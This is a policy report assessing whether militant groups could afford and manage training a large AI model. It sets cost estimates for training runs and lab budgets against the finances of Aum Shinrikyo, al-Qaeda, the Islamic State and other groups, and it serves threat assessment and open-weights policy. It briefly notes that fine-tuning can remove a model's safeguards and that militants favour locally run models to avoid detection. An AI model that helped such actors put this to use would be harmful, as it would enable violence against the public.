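# Could a terrorist group train a large AI model? The evidence from militant groups' money and technical programs

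## Why ask whether a militant group could train its own AI model?

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets its abilities from training, a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish them for anyone to download, and these are called open weights.

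Militant groups, meaning organizations outside any government that use violence for political or religious ends, already use models that companies built. *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State are both adopting AI* (Harmouch, 2026) describes how two of the best-known groups are doing so. No militant group is publicly known to have trained a large model of its own. Whether one could depends on money, engineers and organization, and the question matters to policy because of a dispute over open weights.

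### The argument that withholding weights is futile

Some people argue that withholding the weights of a dangerous model does little for safety, because determined actors will build an equivalent model or get one from somebody else. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a careful version of this argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI, they say, has no comparable physical bottleneck, since the core techniques are well known and adversaries can match the best models within months. If restrictions delay adversaries only that long, Kapoor and Narayanan would rather governments strengthen the hospitals, power grids and biological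 safeguards that an attacker might target.

Much depends on who the adversaries are. Kapoor and Narayanan add "especially nation-states" in parentheses. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI programs, similarly claims that "a determined state can always build last year's model". A state has a treasury, universities, and territory where nobody will arrest its engineers. Militant groups mostly lack these things, so a claim that is true of China or France may be false of al-Qaeda. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that a breakthrough in cheap training could undo a policy that relied on restrictions alone. That warning matters only if training is still too expensive for some of the people the restrictions target.

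"They will get it anyway" can mean two things. A group might build a model, which depends on the group's own resources, or it might download, steal or rent one that somebody else built, which depends on what developers and governments do. Theft is a real possibility. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on persuasion by AI, points out that stolen weights, unlike a stolen centrifuge, can be copied across the whole internet. But if militant groups cannot build models, then any capable model they have was first built by a much richer organization, and that organization's decision about release matters more than "they will get it anyway" implies.

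The dispute intensified in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed an open letter asking the US government to leave open weights unrestricted, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign. He denied wanting a ban, but wrote that developers cannot withdraw weights after release and have great difficulty monitoring their use. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

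This report tests the premise that militant groups cannot muster the resources to train a large AI model. Researchers have taken both sides. *Artificial Influence* put GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, probably for millions of dollars, within reach of many corporations and "potentially some well-funded terrorist groups". In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) expected the largest training runs to soon become too expensive for all but the best-funded organizations.

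These positions are compatible because they concern different models. A group that spent its savings on reproducing GPT-3 today would get a much worse model than it could download for free. Matching the newest models from the leading companies would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Between these extremes, *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that a usable system for Brazil or Mexico would cost 8 to 14 million dollars. The relevant standard for the futility argument is a model good enough that withholding its weights would have been worthwhile. That rules out GPT-3 and probably many newer models.

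### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the text before it. Training starts with random weights, so the first predictions are random too. The computer compares each prediction with the token that came next, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

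Running a finished model takes far less computation than training it, because the weights stay fixed and the computer only has to calculate predictions. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, while running the model takes two per weight for each token it writes. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 trillion trillion operations, while a thousand-token answer takes about 140 trillion. The training run uses as much computation as about 45 billion such answers, and the developer has to pay for all of it before the finished model can produce one. The true gap is wider because developers also pay for experiments and failed attempts.

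Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small set of data, using the same procedure but starting from weights that already work. Fine-tuning the model above on 10 million tokens, which is a lot of text for a narrow purpose, would take less than a millionth of the original computation. Ordinary developers often prefer fine-tuning for this reason, as *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) observed when training a leading model from scratch already cost tens of millions of dollars. People with bad intentions can save money in the same way. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) said that initial training might remain "prohibitively expensive for many actors" but predicted that targeted fine-tuning for dangerous purposes would stay far cheaper than building from scratch.

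Open weights let people who could never afford to train a large AI model run and fine-tune an existing one. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, says open weights have the benefit of bringing less-resourced actors into AI research and development, but militant groups are also less-resourced actors. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to release advanced models, warns that fine-tuning can get around a model's built-in safeguards and that nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Open weights also offer privacy. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke quote a user of an Islamic State chat server who recommended models that run on one's own computer because no company can see the questions or report them to the police.

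### Three tests

In *Designing Danger*, an introduction to case studies of complex engineering by armed groups, Ackerman (2016) wrote that threat assessments depend largely on judging a group's desire and capability. Capability here has three parts, and each is a separate test.

Whether a group can pay for computing depends on how much money it has left after supporting its fighters and their families and running a war, so its income is a poor guide. It also depends on whether a supplier will take the money.

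Training a large model takes engineers who have done something like it before, because written instructions convey only part of the skill. Broekaert and Clarke draw on research that separates explicit knowledge, which can be written in a manual, from tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice. They give the example of 3D-printed weapons, where owning the manual is very different from having designed, printed and tested a weapon. How far this applies to computing is debatable, because so much of a programmer's work is already in writing.

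Can the group manage the work for months while the authorities pursue it? In *The Terrorists' Dilemma*, as summarized by Broekaert and Clarke, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro describes a trade-off that every clandestine organization faces. Time that members spend hiding is time lost to the project, and the messages that keep the project organized also help the police find the group. Training a model also involves a great deal of experimentation, and Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian write in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, that extensive experimentation exposes a group to surveillance and infiltration.

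Failing any one of the three tests is enough to stop a group. Money buys very little if the group has no engineers, and engineers may be killed before they finish if the group can't protect them. According to Broekaert and Clarke, so many of the Islamic State's skilled engineers were dead by the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017 that the quality of its vehicle bombs declined, even though the group had years of practice in making them. Passing one test can also make another harder to pass. Holding territory brings in taxes and recruits but exposes the group to air strikes. Going underground protects its members but makes it much harder to hire specialists or buy anything in bulk.

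A group that could train a model might not want to. Guns and a few types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. CSIS attributes this preference to the risk that a new weapon will fail, which would embarrass the group and waste scarce resources. Byman and Subrahmanian expect groups to rely overwhelmingly on commercial and open-source tools rather than "internally developed frontier systems". A group that can download a good model has little reason to train one, so the fact that no group seems to have tried is weak evidence that none could.

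### Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

Three groups come up again and again in discussions of what militants can achieve technically.

Shoko Asahara founded the religious movement Aum Shinrikyo in Japan in the 1980s. He preached that a world-ending war was coming and that his followers would survive it. In March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Police then arrested the group's leaders, and in 2018 Japan executed Asahara and twelve other members.

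Osama bin Laden and his associates founded al-Qaeda in Pakistan in 1988, near the end of the Soviet war in Afghanistan. The group aimed to drive the United States out of Muslim countries and overthrow governments there that it considered illegitimate. It planned the September 11, 2001, attacks from Afghanistan, lost its bases there in the American-led invasion that followed, and survives mainly through regional affiliates.

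The Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq and broke with al-Qaeda. In 2014 it captured the city of Mosul and declared a caliphate, a state under its version of Islamic law, across parts of Iraq and Syria, where it taxed and governed millions of people. It lost the last of that territory in 2019, but its affiliates in Africa and Afghanistan are still fighting.

These three groups stand out because they combined wealth with technical ambition. Aum had many scientists and engineers and, as CSIS notes, achieved limited weaponization. Al-Qaeda invested in unconventional weapons while it had a safe haven. The Islamic State had a government's sources of revenue and developed an armed drone program without a state sponsor, an achievement that Broekaert and Clarke single out. Most militant groups have never had comparable advantages, so if these three could not have trained a large model,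 a typical group probably could not either. This inference does not extend to groups backed by a government, which could give them a model.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

Three cases make a very small, non-random sample. These groups are well known to analysts because they attacked on a large scale and then lost, which left prisoners to question and papers to read. A group that kept a technical program small and quiet would leave much less evidence. Ackerman described systematic comparison across groups, technologies and periods as a neglected subject. The three groups' best-known projects were also weapons programs, and a chemical plant differs from a computing cluster in ways that could make the comparison too pessimistic or too optimistic.

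The sources are biased. Much of what outsiders know about Aum comes from trials and from members in Japanese prisons. For al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, researchers rely on captured documents, interrogations and intelligence agencies' estimates. A prisoner may play down his part in a program, or exaggerate the program to seem important. Intelligence agencies publish selectively, and after missing one threat they have reason to overstate later ones.

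Recent work on Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgency in northeast Nigeria, shows that public knowledge of how militants use AI can lag far behind events. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members over 57 sessions. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports her main finding that both major factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, security and reviewing completed missions, at a time when most analysts thought jihadist use of AI was slow and limited. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that former members said they had begun years earlier. If outsiders could miss that, they could also miss a modest attempt to train a model.

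Even so, Juelich's interviewees described the use of existing models, mostly closed ones, according to Semafor. As of December 2026, no militant group is publicly known to have tried to train a large model, so any judgment of whether one could has to rest on comparing what training requires with what such groups have managed in other fields.

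## What does it take to train a large model in money, machines and people?

Computing is the largest cost of developing a large AI model. Developers train models on GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. They buy these chips or rent them by the hour from a cloud company. They also pay engineers to design the model, prepare the text it learns from and keep thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Outsiders can most easily estimate the cost of the final training run, the one long computation that produces the released model.

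### The final training run

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, uses a short formula for this. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give it in this form:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price of a GPU-hour

FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, by rule of thumb six per weight per token. Peak chip speed is the number of operations a chip could perform in a second if it never had to wait. Denain and Wu use 9.89 × 10¹⁴, or 989 trillion, the peak of the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Utilization is the share of that peak that the run achieves, usually well under half, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Multiplying peak speed by utilization and by 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour, gives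 the operations one chip performs in an hour. Dividing FLOP by that number gives the length of the run in GPU-hours, and multiplying the GPU-hours by the hourly rent for one chip gives the cost.

A training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations would take about 3.4 million GPU-hours, assuming 25 percent utilization, at which each chip performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour. At a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $7 million. A developer with 2,000 chips would finish in about 70 days. The table compares this run with a much larger one on the same assumptions.

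| | Small run | Large run |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (FLOP) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPU-hours | 3.4 million | 560 million |
| Cost at 25% utilization and $2 an hour | $7 million | $1.1 billion |
| Cost at 35% and $1.50 | $3.6 million | $0.6 billion |
| Cost at 15% and $3 | $17 million | $2.8 billion |
| Chips and time | 2,000 chips for 70 days | 100,000 chips for 234 days |
| Models of about this size | DeepSeek V3, GLM-5.3-Flash | Grok 4 |

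The alternative assumptions are the ends of the ranges Denain and Wu consider plausible. They change the cost by a factor of almost five, so $7 million is a central guess and a developer could pay half or twice as much.

DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, and GLM-5.3-Flash, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, are close to the small case. Each uses only a fraction of its weights for any one token, which reduces the number of operations. According to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash uses 18 billion of its 320 billion weights at a time and was trained on text and other media on the order of 30 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, the main part of training took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Z.ai reports that the model scores higher on standard tests than GLM-5.2, an earlier and more expensive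 Z.ai model. A final run of about $7 million can therefore still produce a useful model in 2026, at least for a company that already has Z.ai's staff and experience.

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is close to the large case by Epoch AI's estimate. The leading companies have since multiplied their spending on computing, so their newest models are probably larger, but they rarely publish the figures.

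### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost $5.576 million. V3 was close to the best models of its day, and many people took the figure as the full cost of building such a model. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, partly because investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected.

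The figure is credible for what it covers. In its technical report, DeepSeek multiplies 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. V3 used 37 billion weights at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To do that many in the reported GPU-hours, each chip must have averaged about a third of the peak speed in Epoch AI's formula. That is efficient but plausible, especially as DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at lower precision, which the chips perform faster.

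DeepSeek said in the same report that its cost figure excluded earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data. The figure also omits salaries and assumes rented chips, although DeepSeek used chips it already had. At roughly $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $60 million to buy, more than ten times the reported cost of the run.

The hardware used to train a large model usually costs far more to buy than the training run itself costs. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost $800 million to buy, while the run cost $40 million. The second figure covers only energy and the value the hardware lost during training, which makes sense for a company that will use the chips again. A militant group that wanted only one model, and that no cloud company would serve, would have to find most of the purchase price up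 front.

### Experiments cost more than the final run

Before a final run, developers train many small models to compare designs, use existing models to write synthetic training data, and abandon some models. R&D compute is the total computing bill for this work and the final runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of it. They find that the share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. Both are follower labs, companies that train large models some months behind the leaders on much smaller budgets. Over twelve months ending in 2025, MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute and Z.ai spent $216 million.

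The Chinese companies' totals come from documents they published before listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the operations behind each model the two companies released over a matching period, starting one quarter later because companies pay for computing some months before a release. They then applied the cost formula 50,000 times, each time drawing different plausible values for utilization, rent and the size of any model whose developer had not published enough detail.

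These estimates are rough. Much of MiniMax's share depends on a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12 percent. Denain and Wu also give two ranges for utilization in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model practices tasks and gets a score. The range is 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. Z.ai's total includes only fees to outside suppliers, not the hardware the company owns. Still, MiniMax has the highest share of the three, and final runs would make up most of its bill only if the true share were more than twice the estimate.

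A militant group might not have to pay all of this, because a follower lab's bill covers a whole series of models and the group might want only one. Z.ai, for example, released six versions of its main model in about eleven months. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a single model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of the final run. Denain and Wu's shares imply 4 to 10 times. Computing for the small run's whole project would therefore cost $8 million to $27 million using the first range, or roughly $30 million to $70 million using the second.

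Denain and Wu point out that a latecomer might save money by learning what works from the leaders' papers or by training on the outputs of their models, a method called distillation. If so, follower labs should use a larger share of their computing for final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle it. A beginner would also waste computing on mistakes that Z.ai's engineers stopped making years ago, so the lower multiple is probably optimistic for a militant group.

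### The engineers

Training a large model takes several kinds of skill, and few people have more than one or two of them. Data engineers collect trillions of tokens, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of the mixture should be code, mathematics or ordinary web pages. Researchers choose the model's design and settings by training small versions and predicting how a large one will behave. Systems engineers divide the model among thousands of chips and write the software that synchronizes them.

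Other specialists turn the raw model, which can only continue text, into one that follows instructions and completes long tasks. This work has become much more important. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 has the same design and size as GLM-5.2 and differs only in an extra month of this training, which raised the share of jobs it finished in the company's own coding test by more than half. The training required thousands of practice tasks, each with an automatic check for success. Z.ai builds these tasks largely with its own AI models, but says people still do a considerable part of the work.

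Teams have grown with the models. Cottier and colleagues counted 25 contributors to GPT-3 in 2020, 284 to GPT-4 and 941 to Google's Gemini Ultra, although most contributors worked on the project only part of the time. DeepSeek listed about 200 people in its report on V3, including some who labeled data or worked on the business side. MiniMax had 568 full-time employees in June 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), and Z.ai had 981. Both totals include sales and administrative staff.

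Much smaller teams have trained large models. The paper on OPT-175B, which Meta's researchers built in 2022 to reproduce GPT-3, has only 19 authors. They were professional researchers who used Meta's chips, had help from its technical staff, and followed a design that OpenAI had published two years earlier. About 20 skilled people may therefore be enough to copy an older model, whereas the companies that stay only months behind the leaders employ hundreds.

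Staff pay is a smaller share of the cost than it used to be. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff, including their company shares, accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development costs for four models released between 2020 and 2023. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending in 2025 shows that MiniMax spent $48 million of its $314 million on staff over nine months (15 percent), and Z.ai spent $72 million of its $312 million over six months (23 percent). In the first half of 2026, pay was about 15 percent of operating costs at both companies. The company figures cover all employees and all costs, so they are not strictly comparable with the older estimates, but computing has clearly become the dominant expense.

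Average pay, including shares, was about $240,000 a year at MiniMax and $146,000 at Z.ai. A militant group might get committed members to work for almost nothing, but this would cut the total cost by only about a sixth.

### What goes wrong in a long run

Hardware failures often interrupt large training runs. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, and over one 54-day period the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes about 78 percent of these stops to hardware. Meta's engineers had written software that regularly saved the model's state and restarted the work, so the chips did useful work more than 90 percent of the time. At the same failure rate per chip, a 70-day run on 2,000 chips would stop about once a day. Each idle hour would cost $4,000 in rent, and somebody would have to find the faulty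 machine after each stop unless the team had similar software.

Training can also become unstable. The model's errors should fall slowly, but sometimes they shoot up and stay high. This happened repeatedly when Meta trained OPT-175B, and the team usually went back to a saved copy and continued with smaller adjustments to the weights. Hardware failures also forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier copy while training V3, so an experienced team can avoid much of this trouble.

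Bad data is harder to notice because the run continues normally. OpenAI found that a bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training text, which made some of the model's scores less trustworthy, but decided that retraining would cost too much. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), a team at Anthropic, showed that even a small fault can do real damage. When they repeated 0.1 percent of the training text 100 times, a model with 800 million weights performed only as well as one half its size. A team that discovers such a fault after 70 days has to accept a worse model or pay for the run again.

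### Sums to compare with a militant group's money

The lowest yardstick is the small final run, which costs about $7 million. That covers one successful attempt by an experienced team, on chips that someone is willing to rent to them, but no experiments or salaries. A group that cannot spare $7 million almost certainly cannot train a model like V3 from scratch. Even with that much, it may still be far short of what it needs.

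A follower lab's yearly spending on R&D compute, $140 million to $220 million, better measures the cost of continuing to produce models that people want to use. The range comes from MiniMax and Z.ai in 2024 and 2025, and the lower end is uncertain. Epoch AI's breakdown puts MiniMax's spending at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, while Denain and Wu put it at $141 million for twelve months. If the nine-month figure is right, the yearly total was closer to $190 million, still within the range.

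Follower labs have become much more expensive to run since then. MiniMax spent $253 million on research and development in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026), and $297 million in the first half of 2026 alone. MiniMax attributes the increase mainly to cloud computing for training. Even if all of its employees worked in research, at least $228 million of the half-year's spending was not pay. The same subtraction for Z.ai leaves about $245 million. A follower lab might now spend $450 million or more a year, most of it probably on computing. The older range is still useful because a group that falls short of $140 million falls even further short of today's costs.

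Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models of their day, spend billions of dollars. Epoch AI, relying on press reports, puts Anthropic's R&D compute at $4.1 billion in 2025. Nolan (2026) reported that the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure that year, including the cost of running models for customers (*Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth, and a fear*). Spending in the same category reached $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

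The difference in machines is just as large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centers have as much computing power as about 1.7 million H100s, which have the same peak speed as the H800. If OpenAI could spread the small run across all of its data centers at 25 percent utilization, the run would take about two hours.

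## How much money have militant groups had, and how much of it was free to spend?

A few militant groups have had enough money to pay for a follower lab's computing, probably including Aum Shinrikyo and the Islamic State. Al-Qaeda had far less, even at its height. Published figures measure different things, so it is harder to judge how much the rich groups could have spent on a model.

Income is the money a group receives in a year. Turnover is the money its businesses take in, most of which goes out again to suppliers. Assets are everything the group owns, including land that may take years to sell, and reserves are the part it holds as cash or something close to cash. Disposable money is what a group has left after paying fighters, families, administration and war costs. A group can buy computing with its reserves or its disposable money. To spend more than that, it has to sell other assets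 or cut other spending. Outsiders rarely estimate disposable money, because they would need to know what a group spends as well as what it earns.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum was very rich for a group of its size. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), which the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wrote seven months after the Tokyo subway attack, cites Japanese government estimates that Aum had assets of more than 100 billion yen, then about $1 billion. The group owned 16 properties, a large helicopter, boats and gold bars. Police reportedly found 700 million yen in cash in one building, or about $7 million, which is the cost of the small training run in the previous section.

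Most of this wealth probably came from members. Aum taught that only people who gave up their possessions would survive the coming war, and followers handed over everything from telephone cards to houses in Tokyo. The group charged $10,000 a month for headgear that supposedly matched the wearer's brain waves to Asahara's. It also ran restaurants and computer shops, and it apparently collected $9.2 million from one community in return for leaving.

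Aum probably had much less than the estimated 100 billion yen to spend. Investigators made the estimate within months of the attack, before anyone had tried to sell the property. A Japanese court declared Aum bankrupt in 1996, and when the proceedings ended in 2008, the liquidators had paid victims only about 40 percent of the roughly 3.8 billion yen Aum owed them. Aum had spent or hidden some of its money by then, and forced sales bring low prices, but the liquidators should still have raised far more if Aum had owned anything like 100 billion yen in property that people wanted to buy.

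Aum's payments abroad are a poor measure of its research budget, because nearly all of the reported money went to computer-related companies. According to Japanese press reports that cited police, Aum paid more than $400 million to foreign companies in three years. About $300 million of it went from an Aum computer company to a supplier in Taiwan for computers and parts. Nearly $100 million more went to other computer-related companies, officials told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The other payments in the reports, for radio broadcasts in Russia and for a farm and medicines in Australia, came to about $1.4 million.

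Almost all of the $400 million therefore seems to have bought stock for Aum's computer business. A shop has to spend most of its revenue replacing the goods it sells. Nobody has published Aum's profit margin, but if it sold the goods for 10 percent more than it paid, it would have made about $40 million in three years, or $13 million a year, before rent and other costs. That would have been a useful income for a militant group, but only about a tenth of the yearly turnover.

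### Al-Qaeda

The 9/11 Commission's *Terrorist Financing Staff Monograph* found that Osama bin Laden did not have the inheritance of about $300 million that the US government had for years believed he used to fund al-Qaeda. He received about $1 million a year from around 1970 until 1993 or 1994. The Saudi government then made his family sell his share of their company and put the proceeds in a frozen account. When he left Sudan in 1996, the Sudanese government apparently took his businesses there.

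Al-Qaeda relied on donations instead. A small group of fundraisers collected money from wealthy people in the Gulf, from mosques and from charities, and only some of the donors knew where the money was going. The commission's staff could not substantiate reports that al-Qaeda also made money from drugs and diamonds.

The CIA estimated that al-Qaeda spent about $30 million a year before September 2001. Between $10 million and $20 million of this probably went to the Taliban, who ruled Afghanistan and gave bin Laden a safe haven. That left $10 million to $20 million for training camps, salaries, propaganda and attacks. The 9/11 Commission staff found no evidence of a central reserve, and al-Qaeda seems to have spent money as quickly as it arrived. Its chief accountant reportedly refused to pay $1,500 for a trip to get visas for the September 11 attacks until bin Laden overruled him.

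The attacks cost $400,000 to $500,000, not including overheads such as the training camps. The small training run would cost at least 14 times as much, or about eight times after adjusting for inflation. Al-Qaeda's leaders would have had to expect a great deal from a model to prefer it to several more attacks on that scale.

These figures are uncertain. In April 2001 the CIA wrote that it could not estimate bin Laden's wealth with confidence. Even so, al-Qaeda's whole budget would have to be several times the $30 million estimate to match a follower lab's spending on R&D compute.

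After 2001, arrests and deaths among the fundraisers reduced al-Qaeda's income, and pressure from the Saudi government reduced it further after al-Qaeda attacked Riyadh in 2003. Its costs also fell because it no longer supported the Taliban or ran large training camps. By the time the commission did its work, intelligence analysts tentatively estimated al-Qaeda's budget at a few million dollars a year.

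### The Islamic State

The Islamic State became much richer than al-Qaeda because it ruled cities and oil fields. *Caliphate in Decline* (2017), a study by the London research center ICSR, estimates the group's revenue at up to $1.9 billion in 2014 and at most $870 million in 2016. The main sources were taxes and fees, oil, and looted or confiscated property. Foreign donations no longer mattered much, and ICSR considered ransoms and antiquities sales unlikely to have been major sources.

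Both totals are upper limits, and the 2014 total includes money that the group could take only once. The US Treasury estimated that the Islamic State seized at least $500 million from banks in the parts of Iraq it captured that year. Without this money, its 2014 revenue would have been at most about $1.4 billion.

The Islamic State also had an army and a government to pay for. Aymenn Jawad al-Tamimi, a researcher who collects the group's internal documents, published one month's accounts for Deir ez-Zor, an oil-producing province in eastern Syria, from the winter of 2014 to 2015. Fighters' pay made up about 44 percent of spending and military bases another 20 percent. Most of the rest went to police, public services and aid. The province still spent only about two-thirds of the $8.4 million it took in.

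If the whole group had saved a third of its revenue, it would have had about $600 million left over in 2014. The real surplus was probably much smaller, because oil made Deir ez-Zor unusually profitable and the leadership presumably used the province's surplus to pay for fighting elsewhere. One month in one province is also weak evidence for the whole group. Even a surplus of 10 percent, though, would have been as much as $190 million, which is within the range that MiniMax and Z.ai spent on R&D compute in a year. In 2014 and 2015 the Islamic State could probably have paid for a follower lab's computing without cutting its fighters' pay.

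### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

The best recent figures come from the UN Monitoring Team, a group of experts that reports to the Security Council twice a year on al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and their affiliates. The team relies heavily on what governments tell it, but governments sometimes contradict each other, and some have reasons to hide ransom payments.

By early 2025, the Islamic State's core organization in Iraq and Syria had only about $10 million in cash reserves, according to the team's report to the UN Security Council (2025). Some regional offices had about $2 million each. The leadership had told affiliates to raise their own money.

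In July 2025 the team reported to the UN Security Council (2025) that the Islamic State had cut fighters' pay to between $50 and $70 a month, plus $35 for each family. Pay was lower than ever before and often late. The group had up to 3,000 fighters in Iraq and Syria. Paying 3,000 fighters, each with a family, would cost $3 million to $4 million a year. The whole reserve would cover about three years of pay if the group spent it on nothing else. Spending $7 million of it on a training run would use up about two years of pay.

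The Islamic State's Afghan branch also had about $10 million in savings, some of it in Middle Eastern real estate. Governments told the team that this branch was not short of money for operations. Those operations are cheap, so having enough money for them doesn't mean the branch could afford much computing.

Al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, has a larger and steadier income. The usual estimate is $100 million a year, although one government told the team that it might exceed $200 million. Al-Shabaab runs what amounts to a tax system. It charges large trucks $260 to pass its checkpoints and wholesale shops $120 to $160 a month, and it takes one of every 20 camels a herder owns. The UN Panel of Experts on Somalia finds that this brings in more than enough to fund the insurgency, so al-Shabaab probably does have money to spare.

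The size of that surplus is unclear. Al-Shabaab has 10,000 to 18,000 fighters and spends about a quarter of its operational funds on weapons from groups in Yemen. If those funds equaled its whole income, it would spend $25 million to $50 million a year on these weapons. The small run would then cost roughly as much as two to three months of weapons purchases. Computing for a whole project would cost about $30 million to $70 million by the less optimistic estimate in the previous section, which could exceed a year of weapons purchases.

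JNIM, an alliance of al-Qaeda-linked groups that controls much of rural Mali, is the second-richest al-Qaeda affiliate. It taxes gold mining and transport, smuggles goods and steals livestock. In September 2025 it kidnapped a member of a Gulf royal family and reportedly received a ransom of about $50 million, according to the UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026). Without adjusting for inflation, the ransom was larger than al-Qaeda's yearly budget before 2001, and it would pay for the small run seven times.

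The ransom helped pay for JNIM's advances across West Africa and for al-Qaeda's global network, according to a later UN document reported in *A $50 million hostage ransom funded al Qaeda's Mali offensive, UN says* (Lewis, 2026). JNIM was blockading fuel supplies to Mali's capital at the time and had an obvious use for more weapons and fighters. A group that receives a windfall during a successful offensive is unlikely to spend it on a project that might produce nothing for a year.

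Many other groups are far poorer. The Islamic State's affiliate in Mozambique has demanded ransoms of $50 to $100 and earned $3,000 in one week from a mining area. At $3,000 a week, it would need about 45 years to collect $7 million.

Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis are richer than most of the groups the Monitoring Team covers, and all three have received support from Iran. The US Treasury said in November 2025 that Iran had sent Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group and political party, more than $1 billion since January. UN experts on Yemen estimated that the Houthis, who hold the capital and much of the north, diverted at least $1.8 billion of state revenue in 2019. In 2022 the Treasury put the assets of Hamas's investment office at more than $500 million. These include companies and property in several countries, so Hamas could not spend their full value quickly.

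The Treasury publishes such figures when it announces sanctions, which gives it a reason to choose large ones. Hezbollah and the Houthis also have heavy costs, including pay for tens of thousands of fighters. Still, even a tenth of their wealth would be comparable to a follower lab's computing budget.

### The groups' money against the cost of training

The table compares these sums with the three yardsticks from the previous section: the small run ($7 million), MiniMax's yearly R&D compute ($141 million), and OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute ($5 billion). Older amounts are adjusted to 2025 dollars using US consumer prices.

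| Group and measure | Original amount | In 2025 dollars | Number of small runs | Compared with MiniMax | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, assets, 1995 | $1 billion | $2.1 billion | 300 | 15 times | 42% |
| Al-Qaeda, yearly budget before September 2001 | $30 million | $55 million | 8 | 39% | 1% |
| Islamic State, revenue, 2014 | up to $1.9 billion | up to $2.6 billion | 370 | 18 times | 52% |
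| Islamic State, revenue, 2016 | up to $870 million | up to $1.2 billion | 170 | 8 times | 24% |
| Houthis, diverted state revenue, 2019 | at least $1.8 billion | at least $2.3 billion | 330 | 16 times | 46% |
| Hezbollah, money from Iran, January to November 2025 | over $1 billion | over $1 billion | 140 | 7 times | 20% |
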